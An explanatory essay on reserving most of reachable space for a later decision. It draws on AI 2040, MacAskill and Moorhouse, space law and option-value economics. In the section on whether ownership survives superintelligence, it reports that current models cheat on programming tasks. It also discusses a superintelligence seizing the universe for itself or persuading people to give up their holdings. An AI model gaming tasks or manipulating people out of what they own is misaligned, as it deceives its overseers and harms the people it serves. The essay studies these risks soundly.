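# Reserving Most of the Universe for Later Decision: Partial Division, Waiting and the Security of What Is Held Back

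## What there is to divide and why the question could arise soon

Outer space holds almost all the matter and energy that people or their machines could ever use, and no one owns any of it. If humanity becomes able to settle other stars, it will have to decide who gets what. An agreement could divide all reachable space once, giving each person, country or other claimant a permanent share. Or it could divide only a small part at first (the first share) and leave the rest (the reserve) unowned until a later decision.

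Dividing everything at once settles ownership before anyone has built much worth fighting over, and owners can start using what they hold. It also fixes the outcome while nobody knows much about what the space is good for. A reserve keeps the larger choice open, but someone has to guard it in the meantime and someone has to decide how it ends.

Writers on the long-term future have begun to propose how much of the universe to allocate now and how much to leave for later. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of how AI might develop, ends in a world where people hold property rights over galaxies. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, objects that those rights would make one decade's distribution of wealth permanent. It proposes allocating the first 1,000 light-years around Earth now and leaving each later shell, also 1,000 light-years thick,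 to some future competition or civic process.

### From sunlight to galaxies

Power, the energy available per second, is a rough common measure for comparing a planet, a star and a galaxy. The figures below come from *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021), a survey of the physical limits on what a civilisation could reach.

| What supplies the power | Watts | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
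| Humanity's present use | 1.2 × 10¹³ | |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 17,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion |
| The stars of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 100 billion |
| The stars of the affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 billion |

The last row needs some explanation. Space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never catch the most distant galaxies however long it travels. Ord proposed the name "affectable universe" for the region it can reach, a sphere about 16.5 billion light-years in radius that shrinks very slightly each year. The sphere contains roughly 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Telescopes see much further than that: fewer than one in twenty of the galaxies now observable lie within reach. (The average galaxy is much fainter than the Milky Way,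 which is why 20 billion galaxies yield only a billion times its light.)

These are upper bounds. A craft that averages a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a tenth as far, and so a thousandth as much matter, though that still includes about 20 million galaxies. The boundary assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe continues to accelerate.

"A little" can therefore be a negligible fraction of what is reachable and still make every owner far richer than anyone is today. Suppose the first share were the solar system alone. It would contain one star out of at least 10²¹, and the reserve would hold the rest. Dividing the Sun's output equally among eight billion people would give each of them about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, which is a quarter of all the sunlight that falls on Earth and some four thousand times what the whole of humanity uses today.

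### Collectors and probes

A civilisation would have to surround the Sun with collectors to use its whole output. The usual design is a swarm of separate mirrors, each in its own orbit, known as a Dyson swarm after the physicist Freeman Dyson. Stuart Armstrong, who studied the subject at Oxford University, explains in the talk *The far future of intelligent life* that half the mass of Mercury, spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, would make a layer about half a millimetre thick, which is plenty for mirrors. Armstrong considers it more cautious to assume that a planet would be taken apart than to assume that engineers will invent materials good enough to make this unnecessary.

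Reaching other stars would require a different machine, the self-replicating probe. This is an uncrewed craft that lands on an asteroid or planet and uses local energy and raw material to build copies of itself, along with whatever else its instructions specify. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) compares it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a very large factory that makes more acorns. The paper's upper limit on size is a deliberately conservative design from 1980 that weighed 500 tons and needed 500 years to copy itself. The paper's own model weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Data would add little weight, since a few grams could store all the plans and programs at the density of DNA. The paper estimates that a civilisation with collectors already around the Sun could power the launches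 with about six hours of their output.

No living person needs to travel for space to be settled, which changes how fast settlement could happen. *Space governance*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, contrasts two ways in which people might spread beyond Earth. In one, settlements grow over a century or more, with time to correct mistakes. In the other, someone launches a great many probes within a short period, and those probes and their copies settle most of the places that are ever settled. Recalling them could be very difficult. The date that matters for a reserve would then be that of the first launches, which may come billions of years before the last arrivals.

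### Why advanced AI could bring the question forward

Armstrong and Sandberg assumed only that self-copying machines and artificial intelligence would become available "over the next few millennia". On that timetable, people could wait many generations before setting rules for distant galaxies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, base the main argument for a much shorter timetable on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, was growing at least 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the stock of computers for running models was growing about two and a half times. This growth barely affects the total while AI does a small part of the world's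 research, but once AI does as much as people do, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

They then ask how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. Their model allows for diminishing returns, since discoveries get harder to make as a field matures and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. On these assumptions, effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade. They raise the requirement to roughly 10,000-fold because laboratory work and clinical trials cannot speed up as easily as thinking can. Even in their conservative case, where the largest training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

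Expanding into space would take industrial growth as well as research. Human labour has always limited how fast factories can multiply, but capable robots would remove that limit because they could build the factories that make more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could then double every few years, or even every few months. At those rates, industry would soon have to move beyond the Earth to keep growing. They calculate that if fusion plants released half as much power as the planet receives from the Sun, the surface would warm by tens of degrees.

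How soon industrial growth would exhaust the solar system depends heavily on the doubling time. Humanity's present power use would have to double about 45 times to equal the Sun's whole output, and about 31 of those doublings would come after it had matched all the sunlight that reaches Earth. This would take about 45 years at one doubling a year, or about 135 years at one every three years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the competition to begin well before the end of that climb. A country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make that lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns, without attacking anybody. They cite as a precedent Russia, which increased its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still draws power from that land. They also think that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to conquer.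 If so, whoever arrives first keeps what they find, which makes the first allocation of the stars permanent.

The AI Futures Project works with similar dates. In its scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted to delay it by ten years. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, but the project plainly regards the technology as near enough to plan for.

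Many people who work on space do not expect rapid expansion soon. *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), from Centauri Dreams, a long-running site on interstellar flight, points out that even the simplest bacterium can grow, which no machine yet built can do. A probe that copies itself is far beyond present ability. 80,000 Hours, though sympathetic to early work on the subject, says that self-sustaining settlements are a long way off even within the solar system. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), from Forethought, which also published MacAskill and Moorhouse, concedes that the people who govern space do not seriously discuss rapid expansion, and supposes that they consider it extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

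Centauri Dreams and MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree less than they seem to, because the first describes what engineers can build today and the second what would follow if AI took over most research. The gap in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is that a century of progress in a decade would not be enough for a technology that was a thousand years away at the old pace, and their conservative case yields only about three hundred years' worth. Interstellar probes could therefore follow soon after advanced AI only if progress accelerated more than that, or if the technology is much closer than "a few millennia". The second is quite possible, since Armstrong and Sandberg chose their figure as a safe assumption, not an estimate. Solar collectors and asteroid mines require much less advanced technology, so the struggle over the solar system could begin while the stars were still out of reach.

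It is also unclear how a long wait would affect rules made now. 80,000 Hours warns that later events, including advanced AI, may erase their effect. But it notes that governments care little about gains in the remote future, which could make them unusually generous in negotiating over them. If so, an agreement about other galaxies might be easiest to reach while nobody expects to go there.

### The law as it stands

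The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main international agreement on the subject. It makes the exploration and use of outer space "the province of all mankind" and forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Under the treaty, no state may annex Mars or acquire it by settling there.

The treaty is much less clear about everyone else. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, a think-tank paper that defends space as a commons, identifies two ambiguities. The ban might bind only states, or also companies and individuals. It might cover only land, or also the ore and ice that someone digs out of it. Common Wealth says that until recently the ban was usually read as covering all of these, on the grounds that private property depends on a state to guarantee it, and a state cannot guarantee title to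 what it may not own.

Several governments have since adopted the looser reading. A 2015 United States law provides for private property rights in space resources, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed their own laws to attract mining companies. The leading space powers never accepted the 1979 Moon Agreement, which would have set demanding rules on natural resources. The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploration, state that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The Stimson Center's *The booming wild west space economy faces a rules deficit* objects that extraction implies ownership or a licence, which the treaty's wording seems to exclude. China and Russia have declined to join the accords.

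Seventy countries had signed the accords by August 2026, according to Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026). The accords are not binding, and they neither amend the treaty nor supply the court or police force it lacks. The United Nations committee on outer space is still trying to agree on space resources. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, records that on 24 September the committee held the first of six planned meetings between its regular sessions.

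The American position became more expansive in tone on 3 November 2026, when President Trump issued a proclamation, *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (White House, 2026). It declared the solar system and all of space beyond Earth "the province of all humans" and open to development, use and "a permanent presence by American citizens", consistent with the country's international obligations. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, notes that the document provides neither direction nor money, and it claims no territory. But Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told Smith that "province of all humans" does not make space a global commons in the legal sense, and that earlier administrations had held the same view.

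The Outer Space Treaty gives anyone who wants a reserve a partial start. It bars nations from owning any celestial body, in principle as far as the most distant galaxy, but it appoints no holder to look after these bodies and sets no procedure for ever releasing them to owners. Its drafters wrote repeatedly of "the Moon and other celestial bodies" and were thinking mainly of the Moon. Forethought notes that it remains unsettled which private uses would breach the rules. On a permissive reading, a company could argue that it was free to take Mercury apart for mirrors, provided that it never claimed to own the planet.

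## The proposals for dividing a little now and the rest later

Most proposals for a reserve take up only a sentence or two in a longer work about AI, and all date from 2025 or 2026. Two come from the debate over the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. Its epilogue describes the main alternative to a reserve, a world in which people own galaxies outright and may sell them.

### Galaxies for sale

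Six people wrote the scenario, and they put their ideas about space in the epilogue and a supplement, the Space Governance Plan, rather than in the main text. The project's website lists the supplement under "Speculative Analysis". Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team worried that discussing which auction should decide who gets how many galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

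The scenario puts a long wait before the division, so it does not ask today's governments to divide space. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and in the mid-2030s they hold AI at roughly the level of the most gifted humans while researchers learn to make it trustworthy. Around 2040 governments give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear launches, and superintelligence follows. The superintelligences then settle whatever philosophical questions they can and advise human governments about space. Alexander adds that the date mainly serves the story, and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence would be safe, people should give them that long.

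In the division described by the LessWrong reply to the scenario, people around the world receive permanent claims to space, which they may trade for assets on Earth. Anyone who was rich before advanced AI arrived can therefore buy up other people's galaxies. The epilogue treats the resulting underclass, which would be rich by the standards of 2026, as a tolerable flaw in a very good outcome. It also includes a plan to give a tenth of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement considers making people wait before they can sell, but concedes that even this is somewhat paternalistic.

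Readers who discussed the plan with the AI Futures Project on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, call the claims "tickets". One of them put the average ticket at about a ten-billionth of everything within reach, or two galaxies. This reader doubted that many people would sell, because all the money on Earth might buy out only a small minority of holders. The LessWrong reply argues that many would sell, citing Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few owners controlled the companies.

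The Russian comparison is inexact, since nobody in the scenario would have to sell a galaxy to cover living expenses. Alexander reports that everyone receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But a comfortable income does not make a galaxy millions of light-years away useful to anyone. Many holders might sell theirs for very little, and buyers would then need far less money than the forum reader supposed.

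According to the LessWrong reply, concentrated ownership would matter even if everyone were comfortable, because a galaxy is a store of usable energy and more energy can keep a mind running longer. A bigger house soon stops adding much to a person's life, but extra years may keep adding to it. Someone with a thousand galaxies could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long as someone with one. It is unclear whether people would want to live that long. If they did, the owner of one galaxy would die very late by our standards but still miss almost all the years that the richer owner had.

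The prospect of a permanent division could also do harm before the division happened. The supplement warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide the shares, they will spend the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The LessWrong reply uses this warning to criticise the epilogue. It argues that if wealth at the arrival of advanced AI buys permanent ownership of galaxies, people have strong reasons to grab wealth now, take reckless bets and fight any safety measure that might delay their gains. A reserve would weaken that motive but not remove it, because even a small first share would be an enormous prize.

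Some of the forum discussion supports the epilogue. When one reader objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, another answered that the obvious alternative was an all-out struggle over whose values would prevail, and that agreeing to live and let live on religion had worked better than most other deals people had tried. The scenario also forbids slavery and torture everywhere. A critic asked what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful forever. The defender expected few owners to do this, and thought that even those who did would change over a billion years.

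That exchange shows the appeal of early division, which gives rival groups an alternative to fighting. But the critic's question is a bigger problem for permanently granting everything than for granting a small part, because a reserve would let later people see what the first owners had done with their galaxies before handing out any more.

The epilogue's rules are also less firm than its critics sometimes imply. One author replied on the forum that AIs might become good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all of these problems, and that people should mostly leave such questions to them. The team had wanted to give a concrete sketch of what the answers might look like, but an AI adviser could just as well recommend a reserve.

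### Four ways to draw the line

The LessWrong reply offers two remedies, which its author thought of in a few minutes and does not defend as finished designs. One would forbid owners from selling their shares, pledging them or leasing them for a thousand years, much as Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. This would stop the rich from buying up galaxies, but it would also block trades that both sides wanted, and it would still divide everything now. The other would hold everything more than 1,000 light-years away in reserve.

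According to the reply, the supplement had already suggested something similar, but with a limit on quantity. Owners would receive a tenth of all resources at once, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium, with more to follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse had proposed a limit on activity, under which nobody could send probes to settle other star systems without wide approval. In August 2025 MacAskill, writing for Forethought, suggested rules that would take effect only once some condition was met, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's.

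| What draws the line | Owned at first | Unowned | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Everything within 1,000 light-years | Every shell beyond, each 1,000 light-years thick | A competition or civic process for each shell |
| Fraction | 10% of resources | The other 90% | Dates: a century, a millennium and so on |
| Activity | Nothing outside the solar system | All other star systems | Wide approval |
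| Condition | Whatever existing law allows | Whatever the dormant rule covers | Nothing, unless the drafters add an expiry date |

A limit based on distance is easy to state, and a colony 1,200 light-years out breaks it whatever the colony's purpose. The limit also gives the first owners far more room than the solar system alone would, since it covers a region about a fiftieth as wide as the Milky Way. The LessWrong reply would let present wealth shape the first division if politics required it. Its main aim is to keep later rounds open so that people can correct the mistakes of one round in the next.

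But the first owners would enter those rounds with advantages. One commenter on the reply objected that property is power, and that the rich can pay for laws that make them richer. The reply accepts that some people might use their holdings to enhance their abilities, and that later competitions would need to compensate for this. Another commenter expected people to copy themselves, or to raise large numbers of loyal offspring, to collect more shares. The reply's author would count all the copies of a person as one claimant. Someone would then have to decide how far a copy must diverge before it counts as a separate person. A single early division largely avoids the problem, because the list of claimants closes before the copying starts.

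A schedule by fraction sets a date for each release, which a competition or a vote cannot guarantee. But someone has to choose which tenth comes first. The nearest tenth of reachable space extends more than seven billion light-years from Earth, so this schedule could give away vastly more at the start than the 1,000-light-year rule. The first share could instead be a tenth of every galaxy, which would leave owned and reserved regions side by side in each one. As the LessWrong reply reports it, the schedule also leaves open whether each later 10% is a share of the original total or of what remains, and whether the later portions would go to the original owners or to everyone then alive.

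Governments can forbid the settlement of other star systems without first agreeing on how to divide them. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that any new space law or treaty include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or claims to resources there, conditional on international agreement. A variant would allow such travel only after inspectors had verified that its purpose was scientific. MacAskill thinks negotiators might accept such a clause without much resistance.

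The exception for science would be hard to police. If a self-replicating probe can weigh 30 grams, as Armstrong and Sandberg supposed, a research craft could easily carry one, and inspectors would have to examine its software as well as its cargo. "Wide approval" also needs a definition. A veto for every state would let any one of them keep the stars closed for ever, while a rule that required only a few powers to agree would let those powers open the stars for themselves.

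A ban on interstellar settlement also leaves the solar system open to whoever gets there first. Forethought therefore lists restrictions that could apply within the solar system, such as banning the use of certain kinds or quantities of space resources, or requiring multilateral approval before anyone claims them. These would constrain industry much sooner. The essay estimates that a near-term agreement to leave unclaimed space resources alone would reduce the maximum size of an industrial boom by a factor of about a billion, because industry would be limited to the sunlight that falls on Earth.

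A dormant rule requires the least of the governments that sign it, and those that regard an intelligence explosion as fantasy give up nothing they value. But once an intelligence explosion begins, whoever is ahead has the most to lose by complying, and so the most reason to deny that it has begun. The 1% threshold is easier to measure, but it depends on what counts as the space economy. A total that included satellite television and navigation would reach 1% much sooner than one confined to mining and manufacturing off Earth.

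The 1% threshold might also give little warning. A space economy 1% the size of the Earth's would need fewer than seven doublings to match it, if the Earth's economy did not grow. That would take about 20 years if the space economy doubled every three years, but less than two years if it doubled every three months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think either rate is possible. The threshold also determines when the restraint begins but not when it ends. MacAskill suggests that new laws could lapse unless renewed, perhaps after 20 years or after AIs had done a set amount of computation.

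An agreement could combine several of these lines. A treaty might take effect once the space economy passed 1% of the Earth's, forbid settlement beyond the solar system, and later release other stars a tenth at a time. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) suggests another point at which the wait could end. It develops a suggestion from the *AI 2040* supplement that every departing probe should carry an AI to enforce basic rules, and it would hold the probes back until people had reflected enough to write those rules well. It also says there is a case for waiting until technology is nearly mature, when people would know better which dangers the rules had to cover. The wait would then end when the work that justified it was finished, although someone would still have to declare it finished.

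None of these rules would be effective without the consent of the United States, whose government currently wants more settlement of space. Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, reports that the proclamation of November 2026 asserts a right to develop and settle the solar system under American law. Limits on asteroid mining would immediately conflict with that policy. A ban on settling other stars would hardly affect anything Americans can do today, and it would cover almost everything a reserve is meant to contain.

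### Whether ownership would survive

The epilogue and the proposals for a reserve all assume that an agreement about space would still bind people or machines far more powerful than those who made it. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that property rights would not survive superintelligence, because they are entries in government databases that hold only while someone backs them with force. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. Humans would be in the Aztecs' position if a superintelligence preferred to keep the universe for itself.

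The essay also covers less hostile possibilities. A superintelligence that strictly respected contracts could still persuade people to sign away their galaxies. Rival superintelligences might lose less by respecting one another's holdings than by fighting, but humans would not be part of that arrangement. And an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

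Replying in the comments, Alexander agreed that nobody gets anything if AI turns out to have goals of its own, but he thought ownership could survive if AIs kept following the kind of written specification that companies train them on today. Such a specification instructs an AI to serve its users, obey the law and perhaps defer to a corporate board, but not to redistribute the world's wealth. The executives and officials in charge would be rich people with a stake in the existing order, and events would move too fast for anyone to replace it, so money might keep its value.

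Others in the discussion were unconvinced. One pointed out that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that training on a specification has not given them the goal of following it. Another asked why shareholders would matter once a small committee controlled the most powerful AI, since new elites have often displaced old ones after a change in technology. Alexander answered that the head of an AI company could not take control alone and would need the cooperation of the business and government leaders on the committee, some of whom might be the company's largest shareholders. With that much of the existing order involved, the committee might keep money for some of the same reasons people keep it now.

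Alexander's account is plausible for the first years after superintelligence, when many of the same people would still be in charge, but ownership of galaxies has to last much longer. A probe needs at least ten million years to reach a galaxy ten million light-years away, and its owner gets nothing unless their claim to the galaxy is still recognized when it arrives. *Dos Capital* sets out the premises behind the forecast that investors will end up owning galaxies. One of the unstated premises it lists is that property claims are "indefinitely respected at unlimited scale". Selling galaxies cheaply would make that premise harder to believe, because a government a thousand years from now could decide that the buyers had paid absurdly little and cancel the trades while their probes were still on the way.

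A reserve is no safer from a hostile superintelligence than galaxies that already have owners, because such an AI would ignore a rule against settlement as readily as a title deed. In *AI 2040*, people deal with that danger by making AI trustworthy before they divide anything. The essay's point about a benevolent AI, however, favours waiting. If such an AI would revise an arbitrary distribution of wealth, it might have to take galaxies back from their first owners, but it could hand out a reserve without taking anything from anyone.

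## What it is worth to keep the choice open

Economists worked out the case for postponing an irreversible choice while studying forests and wild land. Planners in the early 1970s normally estimated the average benefit of building on a piece of land and of leaving it wild, then picked whichever was larger. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that this method leads to too much building, because building cannot be undone while land left wild can still be built on later. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

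Economists call the gain from keeping such a choice open its option value. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value", because "option value" already referred to a quantity that depends on people's dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that the older quantity, unlike quasi-option value, can be negative. Quasi-option value matters even to someone who cares only about average outcomes.

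### Wild land and perennial corn

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the argument as a choice over two periods. In the first, a planner either permanently develops a tract of wild land or leaves it alone. The planner knows what each choice will yield in that period but not in the second. By the start of the second period, the planner has learned what each choice will yield then, and can still develop the land if it was left wild.

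Let P be the second-period benefit of land that is still wild, and D the second-period benefit of developed land. E stands for expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Then:

Option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The first term is the planner's expected value from learning P and D and then taking the larger. The second is the expected value from choosing in advance, knowing only the averages of P and D. The difference is never negative, because a planner with better information can always make the choice they would have made without it.

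Fisher and Hanemann work through a partly invented case. A wild relative of corn grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it is perennial, so breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow, but developing the land could wipe it out. They assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit, and a 90% chance that developing it would. On average, development was worth $3.1 billion in the second period and preservation only $0.8 billion. The option value still came to $328 million, so the planner should leave the land alone unless developing it immediately would earn at least that much more during the first period.

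If the research yields nothing useful, the planner can still build in the second period and loses only the first period's extra profit. Similarly, people who hold galaxies in reserve can still divide them later, and lose only the use owners would have made of them in the meantime and whatever drifts out of reach.

A company faces a similar choice when it can build a factory now or wait to see next year's price. Fisher shows that the two problems are mathematically equivalent, and that delay has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting and is still free to use it. The argument for waiting therefore holds only if the act is irreversible, people learn something by waiting, and they act on what they learn. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis also stresses that uncertainty and irreversibility are not enough to make waiting worthwhile without a chance to learn more.

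The formula does not give the amount to hold back. Fisher and Hanemann assume that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, found that some of the results need modifying when the planner can develop any fraction of the land. Someone who hands out a small first share and reserves the rest is also choosing a fraction.

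### How much risk the wait can bear

Suppose that dividing all reachable space now has a 0.6 probability of being the right decision and is worth nothing if it is wrong. If the best outcome is worth 1, dividing now is worth 0.6. Suppose also that waiting gives people a 0.5 probability of finding the right answer and following it. If they fail, they can still divide everything as they would have today, which is worth 0.6. Waiting is then worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8, so the option value is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

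Someone might seize the reserve before the wait is over. If the chance of that is s, and seizure leaves nothing of value, waiting is worth 0.8(1 − s). This is more than 0.6 as long as s is below 25%.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the limit changes a great deal with them:

| Chance that dividing now is right | Chance that people find and follow the right answer | Value of waiting without seizure | Waiting wins if the chance of seizure is below |
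|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 54% |

Someone who is already 90% sure how to divide the universe should accept almost no risk from waiting. So should someone who doubts that people will learn much or act on what they learn. The case for a reserve is strongest for people who distrust both the present plan and their ability to pick a better one today, but expect to choose better later.

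The example understates the case for waiting in two ways. Whoever seized the reserve might do something worthwhile with it, and if that were worth 0.3, the limit would rise from 25% to 40%. An early division could also collapse. A 10% chance of collapse would reduce the value of dividing now to 0.54, and waiting would then be better at any chance of seizure below about 32%. The choice therefore depends on how much more danger a reserve faces than a set of owners would.

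### Whether trade could repair a bad division

If people could easily correct a bad division, they would have little reason to wait. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay usually has some downside and sometimes means losing an opportunity altogether. A government could cancel a title to a distant galaxy much more easily before anyone had sent a probe there than after the owner's machines had arrived. Launching a probe is therefore harder to reverse than signing a treaty that hands out galaxies, but such a treaty would give the new owners a strong reason to launch.

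In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the first division need not determine the final one. They defend markets and democracy as the best way to run even a civilisation spread across the stars. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever values them most, and an owner who hoards a resource gives others a reason to invent a substitute. If a company still becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

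They therefore oppose both common ownership and equal shares for everyone. Common ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to use, and equal shares would be so small that too many people would have to agree before anyone could do anything large. They think clear titles to medium-sized holdings tend to work best, even if each holding goes to whoever takes it first.

This is a good answer if the only mistake in a division is that some galaxies went to people with little use for them. Those people can sell, and nobody has to wait for philosophers to finish their work. But the owners of Standard Oil were subject to a government much stronger than they were, which might not be true of someone who owned a thousand galaxies. Inventors can find substitutes for a scarce metal, but no one knows of a substitute for usable energy. Trade also doesn't help anyone the first division overlooked,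 because they have nothing to offer in exchange.

### What people might learn

People might be wrong about who counts as a claimant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses digital minds, beings with experiences that would run on computers. Nobody knows what it takes for a machine to be conscious. It is also unclear what death means for a being that can split into copies or restart from stored data, or how to weigh the interests of thousands of nearly identical copies. Digital minds could eventually make up almost all the claimants if each copy counts as a person, but they have no claim if none is conscious.

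Companies may make these questions harder to answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect customers to want AI companions that appear to have feelings, whether or not they do. Developers would also have reasons to train their AIs to deny being conscious or to say that they enjoy serving people. The paper compares the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, bred to grow as fast as possible with no say in the matter. An owner who wrongly assumed that such beings were not conscious could cause suffering throughout a galaxy.

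Even the ban on torture and slavery in *AI 2040* depends on questions that nobody has answered yet, such as what makes an experience bad. The AI Futures Project concedes in its supplement that an advanced superintelligence might have to think for some time to work out exactly what the ban covers.

Moral views can change a great deal in a century. MacAskill and Moorhouse list decolonisation, universal human rights and the animal rights movement among the changes between 1925 and 2025. If governments had divided the stars in 1925, European empires would have negotiated on behalf of much of Africa and Asia. There is no particular reason to think that such changes will stop in 2026. Philosophers still disagree about population ethics, which asks how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people, and the answer directly affects how galaxies should be used.

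Discoveries in physics could also affect the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse include quantum gravity among the subjects that people know they do not fully understand. If the expansion of the universe turned out not to keep accelerating, less would be lost by waiting.

None of this research requires anyone to settle another galaxy first. That matters because Fisher and Hanemann assume that the planner learns just as much whether or not the land is developed, which they had called "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). The assumption is reasonable in their corn example, since botanists learn about a wild grass by studying it rather than by developing the land where it grows.

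Waiting is less reasonable for questions about how people would live in space. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that people cannot put into words much of the knowledge an economy needs. They reveal it when they make choices at real prices, and some of it may not exist until they do. Nobody can work out by thought alone what people would do with a star system, or whether settlements would keep their agreements with one another. That is a reason to hand out a first share and watch what happens, since people would learn much less if everything were held in reserve.

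### A long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord (2020) and William MacAskill (2022), both quoted by Goldstein and Salib, recommend a long reflection, a period in which society is "safe from calamity" and can debate what makes a good life. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading across the stars. 80,000 Hours also favours a period of reflection before any such expansion, because people have very little idea what kind of future in space would be best. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, was more tentative. In its research agenda, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), it asks whether humanity is or will be in a situation that calls for a long reflection.

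Ord suggested that it should last "centuries (or more)", the institute suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill, in a 2018 interview, perhaps a million. The length matters because the risk of seizure accumulates over time. If the total chance has to stay below 25%, as in the example above, the annual risk can be no more than about one in 350 for a wait of a century, one in 35,000 for ten thousand years, and one in 3.5 million for a million years. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, rejects the whole proposal, partly because enforcing it might require a world government.

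People would probably answer the easier questions first, so each further century would teach them less while the danger continued. Eventually, waiting longer would do more harm than good, even if important questions were still open. A reserve therefore needs a way to end before everyone is satisfied.

Goldstein and Salib object that a long reflection would have to stop economic growth. At 3% a year, an economy grows about 360-fold in two centuries. A society that spent those centuries preparing for radical change would have to prevent that change in the meantime, and they wonder whether this would mean banning AI development and space settlement.

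The objection is much weaker against a reserve that begins outside the solar system. If humanity's power use grew as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, it would take more than a thousand years to equal the Sun's output. People could therefore reflect for several centuries and still grow very rich without using another star. If power use doubled every year, however, it would reach the Sun's output within half a century, and a ban on leaving the solar system would then hold back growth, as Goldstein and Salib fear.

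They also discuss letting a superintelligence do the reflecting. It might get through millions of years' worth of human thought in an hour, which would leave almost no time for a seizure. But its conclusions could be very different from what people believe, and Goldstein and Salib point out that forcing everyone to obey them would be illiberal. If people were free to ignore the conclusions, they might, and then the learning would not affect the decision.

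### Why later decisions might be worse

The worked example assumes that people who fail to find and follow the right answer do no worse than we would today, which may be too generous. Suppose their values had deteriorated, so that their choice had only a 0.2 chance of being right. Waiting would then be worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6, the same as dividing now, even with no danger of seizure. The proof that option value is never negative does not rule this out, because it concerns a single planner whose aims stay the same.

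MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways values could get worse, or at least stop improving. A dictator with an army and civil service of loyal AIs would not need to worry about supporters changing their minds. Religious believers might alter their own brains, or their children's, to make doubt much harder. False beliefs have usually done some practical harm to the people who hold them, but that harm could shrink if machines did most of the work and people's survival no longer depended on being right.

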